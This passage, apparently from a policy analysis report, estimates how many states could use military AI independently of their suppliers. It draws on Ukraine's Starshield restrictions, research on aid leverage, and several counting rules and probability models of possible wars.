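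Substitutes for Starlink have been poor. Ukrainian teams have tried mobile phone networks, which Russia can jam more easily, and drones that relay radio signals to one another, which are expensive and delay the video. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, works even inside Russia but needs specialists at each mission. Europe's OneWeb has a far smaller network than Starlink. Many Ukrainian drones must go back to the factory before they can use another system.

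It remains unclear who ordered the restrictions. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A senior US official said the president had made no such request. The *Journal* reports that Musk ordered the limits amid tensions between Trump and President Zelensky, which would be consistent with a White House request, but Musk denies responsibility. Zelensky said in November that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*), though a technical fault would be unlikely to stop at the border of occupied territory.

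Washington's demand that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries had little effect. Ukraine paused the strikes for two or three days after Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October, then Zelensky ended the pause the day Starshield failed, saying Russia had not held its fire (Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026)). Starshield does not work over Russia, so Ukraine already used other methods to guide its drones to refineries. If the cap was meant to protect the refineries, it affected the wrong drones, though it could still punish Ukraine for the strikes.

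Intelligence might have given Washington more direct leverage. Zelensky said that Ukraine received no American warning before a ballistic missile strike on Kyiv on 12 October, while Trump denied any interruption and a Ukrainian lawmaker said that sharing continued. *The Washington Post* reported a US threat to end all intelligence sharing if the refinery strikes continued, but UNN's *The US threatens to completely cut Ukraine off from intelligence* (2026) found no official confirmation that Washington had carried it out. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France was supplying two-thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received (VietNamNet's *Quốc gia thay Mỹ cung cấp phần lớn tin tình báo*). He did not explain how he measured that share, and even a large share would be little help if it did not include missile warnings.

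### Statistics on supplier influence

Three wars are too few to show how often suppliers get their way. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, tested whether American military aid makes recipients more compliant. They measured each recipient's cooperation with the United States using events data, which are records of what governments say and do to each other, coded as friendly or hostile. They also controlled for how similar the recipient's preferences were to Washington's, since a state that already agrees with the United States would probably cooperate without aid.

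Two problems make the effect hard to estimate. Aid may change cooperation while cooperation changes aid, and Washington does not choose its recipients at random. Tessman and Sullivan, in *Bang for the Buck?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, covered 1990 to 2004 and used three kinds of model:

- Simultaneous equations estimate the effect of aid on cooperation and of cooperation on aid together.
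- Cross-sectional time series compare many states over many years.
- Heckman selection models estimate which states receive aid, then use that estimate to correct the measured effect of the aid.

With limited exceptions, more US military aid led to significantly less cooperation with Washington. States that cooperated also tended to get less aid afterward. Tessman and Sullivan call this pattern "reverse leverage." One possible explanation is that Washington gives the most aid to states it badly needs, and those states know they can refuse its requests without losing the aid.

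This is evidence against the claim that a supplier controls the states it arms, but it does not show that they act independently in war. Aid is also a poor measure of dependence. Saudi Arabia pays for its American weapons, so it could depend on them heavily while receiving almost no aid. Most of the cooperation in the data concerns ordinary diplomacy, where defying Washington has much less serious consequences than in a war. And between 1990 and 2004, recipients mostly received equipment and training rather than live services like those Ukraine uses.

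Later research makes the result more conditional. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* argues that American counterterrorism aid can work in some states but be counterproductive in those with more pressing priorities, such as a rivalry with a neighbor. *Buying Trouble* (2017), which examines aid and conflict between rivals, warns that assistance may encourage military behavior the donor did not want. Other studies, of United Nations votes, have found that recipients move closer to their donors. These findings need not conflict, because a government may vote with its patron when it loses nothing by doing so and still refuse to make peace with an enemy on its border.

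Sullivan (2012) points out that military aid can enable a state to attack its neighbors against American interests. This fits Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and suggests that forecasters should worry about the states with the strongest quarrels, even those that depend heavily on a supplier that wants peace.

### Stock and service

Turkey and Argentina already held the weapons they needed, while Ukraine needed daily help from its suppliers. A state that already has the weapons can start a war and keep fighting until they run out. If it depends on a continuing service, the supplier has a say for as long as the war lasts, including over where and how the state fights.

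How long a stock of missiles lasts depends on how quickly an army fires them. Argentina fired its five missiles over 27 days. Running an AI model does not use up its chips or weights, so a local AI system resembles Turkey's aircraft more than Argentina's missiles. In a short war, an embargo on new chips would probably come too late to matter.

| What the state relies on | Stock or service | What a supplier can do once the war has started | Closest case |
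|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chips and local weights | Stock | Refuse replacements and newer models | Turkish aircraft, 1974 |
| Its own chips, but no local model | Incomplete stock | Refuse to supply a model; the state can still use any open weights it can get | Super Etendards without Exocets |
| Local weights on rented chips | The weights are a stock, the chips a service | Close the account; the state must move the model to other machines | Ukrainian drones that need refitting for another satellite system |
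| A hosted model | Service | Slow it, restrict certain uses or end it | Starshield, 2026 |

The comparison with Starshield probably understates how easily a state could replace a hosted model. Ukraine cannot build thousands of satellites, but a government with enough chips can switch to a stored open-weight model. How much it would lose depends on how heavily its staff and software relied on the better model. The comparison also doesn't cover aggressors, since none of these wars involved a state that attacked a neighbor while relying on a service its supplier then withdrew. Ukraine was defending itself, which made it politically difficult for Americans to cut it off. An aggressor might lose a hosted model on the first day, and its leaders might give up the attack if they expected that.

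An army with its own chips and weights can still depend on a supplier for data, as with Maven. If its model analyzed American satellite images, the army would keep the model in a cutoff but could lose the images, as the HIMARS units lost their targeting coordinates in March 2025.

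## Counting independent actors under different rules

A forecaster counting AI powers has to classify each state as independent or not, taking into account whether it holds AI as a stock or receives it as a service. Four possible rules for doing this give very different totals.

- Under the strict rule, a state counts only if it passes all four tests: consent, opposition, endurance and renewal.
- Under the short-war rule, a state counts if it could use its AI through a short war even though the supplier objected.
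- Under the permission rule, a state counts if its supplier lets it act, but only against opponents the supplier is willing to see it fight.
- Under the access rule, every state that has the AI counts.

The totals below cover twelve states: the United States and China, the six with national programs (France, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada), and the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel.

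### The strict rule

The strict rule assumes that an independent actor has a capability that no other state can take away. It also assumes that a state that cannot renew its AI loses that capability over time, because its rivals keep improving theirs, and that the contest lasts long enough for the loss to matter.

If independence requires that no other state can take the capability away, no state qualifies, because American chips come from Taiwanese factories and Huawei needs foreign memory. A more useful test is whether a state could keep training competitive models after its main foreign supplier stopped deliveries. The United States could for some years, because it already has most of the world's AI chips. China probably could too, though more slowly, because it makes some chips itself and its developers train strong models on far fewer chips than their American rivals have. Under this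 test, there are two independent actors.

The premise about time is the easiest to dispute. A state whose AI will be out of date in three years can still attack a neighbor this year, and a forecaster who required states to be able to renew their own systems would have to take Britain off the list of nuclear powers. In a race that lasts years, however, a state that cannot improve its systems eventually cannot compete. The strict rule therefore works well for forecasting which state might come to dominate the others, but poorly for forecasting regional wars.

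France and South Korea would count as independent, bringing the total to four, if training a replacement model on foreign chips they already own were enough to meet the renewal requirement. India also trains its own models, but it would probably still fail the endurance requirement because its likely opponents include China.

### The short-war rule

The short-war rule assumes that the war ends before the state's system falls too far behind, that the supplier cannot reach the system, and that the system is good enough against this opponent.

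Some wars are short, such as Turkey's two offensives in Cyprus, which took less than a month, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. But governments plan for short wars more often than they fight them, as Russia found after invading Ukraine in 2022. A state could count under this rule when a war starts but no longer count a year later.

Public information, such as who holds the weights and who administers the machines, is mostly enough to tell whether the supplier can access the system, unless the chips contain a hidden lock.

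How good the system has to be depends on what "decisive" means. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the military advantages of AI with human-level general abilities are uncertain and easy to overstate. Opponents adapt, which limits the chance of an easy victory even for a perfect intelligence. If that is right, a state with an older model is less badly outmatched than it looks, which supports counting it as an independent actor. But its own AI is also less likely to bring a quick victory, so a war may last longer than the state can keep its system running.

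On public evidence, the United States, China and France count as independent actors. India, Japan and South Korea probably do too, if their governments could take control of civilian chips in time, bringing the total to six. The UAE would be the seventh once its own staff ran downloaded weights on the chips it has received, and Saudi Arabia would be the eighth once Humain did the same. Whether Britain and Israel count depends on how fast their governments could take over machines that universities and companies now run. Qatar and Canada are the least likely of the twelve to count, because Qatar's chips are due by 2028 and an American company operates Canada's main subsidized site.

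All these additions assume that a strong open-weight model is enough to make a state independent. No dependent state is known to hold the weights of the best closed models, so a forecaster who requires those would again count only two independent actors.

### The permission rule

A supplier can keep a client out of a war only if it learns of the war in time, objects to it, and is willing to accept the consequences of acting. The client must also have no adequate substitute for what the supplier provides.

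The evidence on how much control suppliers have over dependent states is mixed. Microsoft acted against an Israeli military unit only after a newspaper investigation, and studies of American military aid suggest that Washington often fails to get what it wants from states it needs. But Ukraine found no good replacement for Starlink on its moving drones.

The Starshield speed cap, which applied only over occupied territory, also shows that a supplier can allow its technology to be used in only part of a war. An AI supplier could similarly let a client use a model for air defense but not for planning strikes.

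The rule gives a list of possible opponents for each state instead of a single count of independent actors. Washington would probably tolerate South Korea using American AI against North Korea, Japan against China, and Saudi Arabia against Iran. It would probably object if Saudi Arabia used it against Qatar. In a war Washington supports, all ten dependent states could act, so the count is twelve, including the two producers. Only the producers count in a war it opposes.

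Forecasters rarely learn what a supplier will tolerate until a war is close. Alliances are the best available guide, though the June 2026 order ignored them. A government can also change its mind after fighting starts.

### The access rule

The access rule assumes that a state can begin a war with whatever AI it has on the first day, that the supplier will react too late or not at all, and that fear of a cut-off will not deter the state's leaders. The assumption about the supplier's timing is weak for hosted models, and President Johnson's 1964 letter to Turkey is evidence against the assumption about leaders.

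The rule is still useful for some questions, because armies with hosted models can make mistakes with them, provoke their neighbors, and fight wars that the supplier does not object to. A forecaster interested in accidents should count all of these armies.

All twelve states count under this rule, which sets no natural limit on the number of actors. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public worldwide, and anyone can download Kimi K3. If every member of the United Nations had access, there would be 193 actors and 18,528 pairs.

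| Rule | Count among the twelve | Range | Judgments that move states in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0 to 4 | Whether foreign chip factories disqualify a state; whether France and South Korea can renew well enough |
| Short-war | 6 to 8 | 3 to 12, or 2 if only the best closed models are decisive | Whether governments could take over civilian chips; whether Gulf chips arrive and local staff can run them |
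| Permission | Depends on the war | 2 to 12 | Which wars Washington would tolerate |
| Access | 12 | 12, and up to 193 worldwide | What counts as access |

### Ten states and 45 pairs

The permission rule makes more sense as a count of pairs. Suppose there are two producers and eight client states, all supplied by the same producer. The ten states form 45 pairs:

- 28 pairs of clients,
- 8 pairs of a client and the rival producer,
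- 8 pairs of a client and its own supplier,
- 1 pair of producers.

The table gives the number of pairs that remain under different supplier policies. The third column gives the number of fully independent states that would form the same number of pairs, which is (1 + √(1 + 8P))/2 for P pairs. The last column assumes, as before, that each pair has an independent 1 percent chance of war each year.

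| What the supplier tolerates | Pairs left | Equivalent number of actors | Chance of at least one war in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fights by its clients | 1 | 2 | 1 percent |
| Fights with the rival producer only | 9 | 4.8 | 9 percent |
| Fights with anyone except itself | 37 | 9.1 | 31 percent |
| All fights, or clients that need no permission | 45 | 10 | 36 percent |

A supplier that prevents only attacks on itself removes 8 pairs of possible opponents, while one that also prevents wars between its clients removes 36, because the 8 clients form 28 pairs with one another. The number of possible wars therefore depends much more on whether Washington would stop its clients from using American AI against each other, as in a Saudi attack on Qatar, than on whether it would stop them from using it against the United States.

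Giving every pair the same odds of war exaggerates this effect, because many clients have no quarrel with one another. Suppose instead that the rival producer has a 2 percent chance of war each year with the other producer and with each client, while any two clients have only a 0.2 percent chance. The nine pairs that include the rival would then produce an average of 0.18 wars a year, and adding the 28 pairs of clients would raise the average to about 0.24. The number of pairs would roughly quadruple, but the expected number of wars would rise by less than a third.

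The count also depends on who supplies whom. If each producer had four clients and tolerated fights only against the rival and the rival's clients, 25 pairs of states could still fight instead of 9, because the 16 pairs of clients with different suppliers could now fight each other. India and Pakistan could become such a pair if India relied on American AI and Pakistan on Chinese AI. Neither supplier alone could then stop a war between them by withdrawing AI from both sides.

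### Independence as a probability

Sorting states into independent and dependent throws away information that a forecaster has. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. For forecasting, the probability that a state could use its AI in a given war is more useful than its degree of sovereignty, because the probability refers to a definite event.

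If each of the eight clients has a 0.1 chance of being able to act, they add 0.8 expected actors to the two producers, for a total of 2.8. If each has a 0.5 chance, they add 4, for a total of 6.

One formula can combine the short-war and permission rules. Let s be the chance that a state has a usable system of its own when the war begins, and a the chance that its supplier would allow the war. The state can then act with probability p = s + (1 − s)a. Suppose s is 0.4 for Saudi Arabia. If Washington would allow a war against Iran with probability 0.9, then p = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. If it would allow one against Qatar with probability 0.1, then p = 0.46. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that p can depend on the opponent, so one probability per country is too coarse.

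The expected number of pairs in which both sides can act also depends on whether the clients become independent separately or together. If separately, it is 1 + 16p + 28p², or about 2.9 pairs at p = 0.1 and 16 at p = 0.5. But the clients share a supplier, so one decision in Washington could make all eight independent or none of them. In that case there are 45 pairs with probability p and 1 pair otherwise.

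| Chance that a client can act | Expected actors | Expected pairs if clients vary separately | Expected pairs if all eight move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 | 23 |

Two forecasters who both expect six actors on average could therefore still disagree by nearly half about the expected number of pairs. The right figure for American clients probably lies between the two columns. A general order like that of June 2026 would affect them all, but France would keep its stored weights, while a Canadian ministry would lose its hosted account.

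### What strategists assume about everyone else

No published forecast of how many states will hold militarily decisive AI appears to state a rule for counting them. The closest thing to an explicit rule is in a study of regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a place as having no frontier developer if, by 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a model at the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. The study assumes that only the United States and China host frontier developers.

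California's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and as of October 2026 ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that had reached it. Applied strictly, the rule might therefore exclude China and count only the United States. China's models are far stronger than those of any third state, so a training threshold can exclude a country whose military AI matters a great deal. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass over time. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, but it does not estimate how many states will have produced them.

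Another way to count is by market concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample and American organizations released 68, leaving 17 for all other countries. It also calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, for the nationality of developers, which rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would be just as concentrated, which fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

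The same calculation for individual developers gives about 20 for 2025, compared with two for states. Both figures describe who makes models, but a state that makes none may still be able to run one.

#### Definitions that allow only one winner

Some strategists define decisive AI so that at most one state can have it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States might reassure other governments about its AI, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, which two hostile states cannot both have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that a state with such an advantage could replace the present system, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

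*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses two thresholds, which is more helpful for counting. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces and impose its will on everyone. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. Only one state can have a strategic monopoly, but several could dominate different neighbors at the same time. Dependent states matter mostly at the lower threshold, where the short-war and permission rules apply.

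#### Conjecture's model and the Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper from the London AI company Conjecture, gives dependent states almost no role. Its argument has four steps:

1. Once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the state with the best AI researchers improves fastest, so its lead grows.
2. A large enough lead translates into overwhelming military power, which gives the superpowers a reason to race.
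3. Without an international agreement to stop it, the race ends in one superpower's permanent dominance, a war that a lagging superpower starts before it is too late, or humans losing control of AI.
4. Middle powers can neither win the race nor reliably stop it, so their safety depends on decisions that others make.

The paper discusses two kinds of exception. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI program by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but a threat of nuclear war over a research program is hard to make credible, particularly when nobody can say exactly which step would trigger it.

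In what Conjecture calls the Vassal's Wager, a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins the AI race. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and afterward respects its ally's sovereignty. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). At 50 percent each, it would succeed about 6 percent of the time. Conjecture gives no probabilities, but the calculation helps explain why it thinks so little of the strategy.

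Which rule is right depends heavily on whether the leader's advantage keeps growing. If it does, stored weights soon lose their value against the leader, and the strict rule is right. If progress levels off, a state running an older model on its own chips can still be a useful ally or a dangerous enemy. Conjecture says it cannot forecast that case in detail. Most evidence about dependent states so far, from Starshield to Kimi K3, comes from a world in which no state has such an advantage.

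Chatham House judges one such state, the UAE, more favorably. It describes the country as dependent on American technology but a valued partner and "not a vassal state," because Abu Dhabi used its money and energy to win concessions. Chatham House and Conjecture differ mainly over how long that bargaining power lasts. The United States wants Emirati investment and electricity today, whereas the victorious superpower in Conjecture's scenario would no longer need anything from its ally.

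#### Sabotage and middle powers

Hendrycks and his coauthors expect more than one power to survive the race. They argue that superpowers would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to produce a monopoly, with methods ranging from spying and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. In their view, a state must expect to lose its project if even one rival finds the risk unacceptable.

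Another way to count independent actors is to include any state that could sabotage an AI project. Sabotage takes skilled hackers, well-placed agents or long-range missiles, and a state can have these without a frontier model. Russia could plausibly disrupt an American project even though it trains no frontier AI. A forecast should count such states if it covers wars over AI, but might leave them out if it covers wars fought with AI.

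Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that a "multipolar regime with responsible states" hold the weights of dangerous models, as a compromise between releasing the weights to everyone and letting one state monopolize them. They do not say how many states the regime would include or how to identify them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that disable themselves outside permitted countries or stop working without regular authorization. If Washington required such features in exported chips, states such as Saudi Arabia would no longer count as independent actors in a short war, because they could act only with permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to protect model weights against the most capable spy agencies, so a government might enter the count by stealing a closed model.

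Other proposals would include some states because of their bargaining power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with an executive council of the United States and China and could add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate because of ASML, but a seat would not make it a military AI power.

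Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, uses "middle powers" as shorthand for the G20 members other than the United States and China, which are seventeen countries plus the European and African Unions. He writes that middle powers do not control the compute, model weights or access to advanced systems that they need. If the United States and China withheld their best models for military reasons, the others would have to pick a patron and make themselves too important to cut off.

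That claim now needs qualifying because several middle powers hold open weights and chips, though it remains true of the best models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the resulting choice as one between dependency and weakness, since a state that limits its use of American or Chinese AI may fall behind states that accept it. A state that switched to a weaker model could therefore be added to the short-war count of independent actors but also become easier to defeat.

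#### What forecasting sites ask

Prediction sites have asked related questions without counting states. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asked whether AI would leave one dominant decision-maker instead of several competing powers. In October 2024, the 54 forecasters who had answered put the chance at 50 percent, with a spread from 17 to 74 percent, which is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster. In November 2025, 59 forecasters on the same site gave a 6 percent chance of yes on will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

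Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar" but warns that American strategy must prepare for power to spread among companies as well as states. If a developer could refuse its own government's orders during a war, it would count as another actor even though it is not a state. The June 2026 order suggests that Washington can still make an American developer obey.

### Why fewer actors can still mean more danger

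Most of these counts are based on the assumption that dependence increases safety, because a supplier can veto its clients' wars. But dependence also creates two dangers that a low count doesn't reflect.

States that rely on one model can lose it or suffer from its faults at the same moment. Suppose eight states each have a 2 percent chance a year of a serious AI failure. If they use eight unrelated systems, the chance of at least one failure is about 15 percent, but the chance that all eight fail together is close to zero. If they share one system, the chance of any failure is 2 percent, but every failure hits all eight. The average number of states affected is 0.16 a year in both cases.

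An alliance is far worse off when its members' systems fail together than when they fail at different times. If eight armies lost intelligence analysis or cyber defense on the same day, an opponent would have an opportunity that scattered failures would not give it. The armies could also all make the same mistake, for example by reading the same ambiguous radar track as an attack.

No known military failure has spread across several states through a shared model. The closest event was the June 2026 shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped mid-task because they had built the models into their daily work.

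A state with its own copy of a model's weights can keep running the model if the supplier cuts off access, but the model has the same flaws for every state that uses it. Anyone can study an open-weight model for inputs that mislead it, then use them against every army that runs it. There may be enough different models in use to limit this risk. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the largest supplier on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had only 19 percent of usage. But Chinese open-weight models together accounted for about 66 percent of activity there in July 2026, and armies may not spread their choices as widely as OpenRouter's customers do.

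The other danger is that a supplier can be drawn into a client's war. In the example of ten states, a forecaster who treats all eight clients as extensions of their supplier counts one pair of possible opponents and estimates a 1 percent chance of war each year. But suppose the supplier lets its clients fight the rival producer, each client has a 1 percent chance of such a war each year, and the supplier joins one in four of them. That adds 8 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 2 percentage points, so the yearly chance of a war between the two producers roughly triples, from 1 to 3 percent, even though there are still only two producers.

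Hosting a client's AI could make a supplier more likely to join the client's war than selling it arms did. Turkey's American-made aircraft flew from Turkish bases, so an enemy could attack them without attacking the United States. If a client's targeting software runs in a data center in Virginia, an opponent that wants to stop it has to attack the data center or its networks. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, citing their alleged role in American intelligence, which suggests that a government at war may regard a cloud company's buildings as military targets.

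A rival might also misjudge what a data center is being used for. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary AI services, so that nobody sabotages ordinary services by mistake. A center that runs a client's war doesn't fit neatly into either category. The rival could attack it to weaken the client, and the supplier could mistake the attack for an attempt to cripple its own AI program.

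Clients have reasons to deepen this entanglement. Leicht advises middle powers to become so important to a superpower that abandoning them would do it too much harm. A client that succeeds is safer from a cut-off, but its supplier finds it harder to stay out of the client's wars. The supplier can also use the close relationship to restrain the client, as Johnson did with Turkey in 1964. Nothing yet shows which effect would be stronger for AI.
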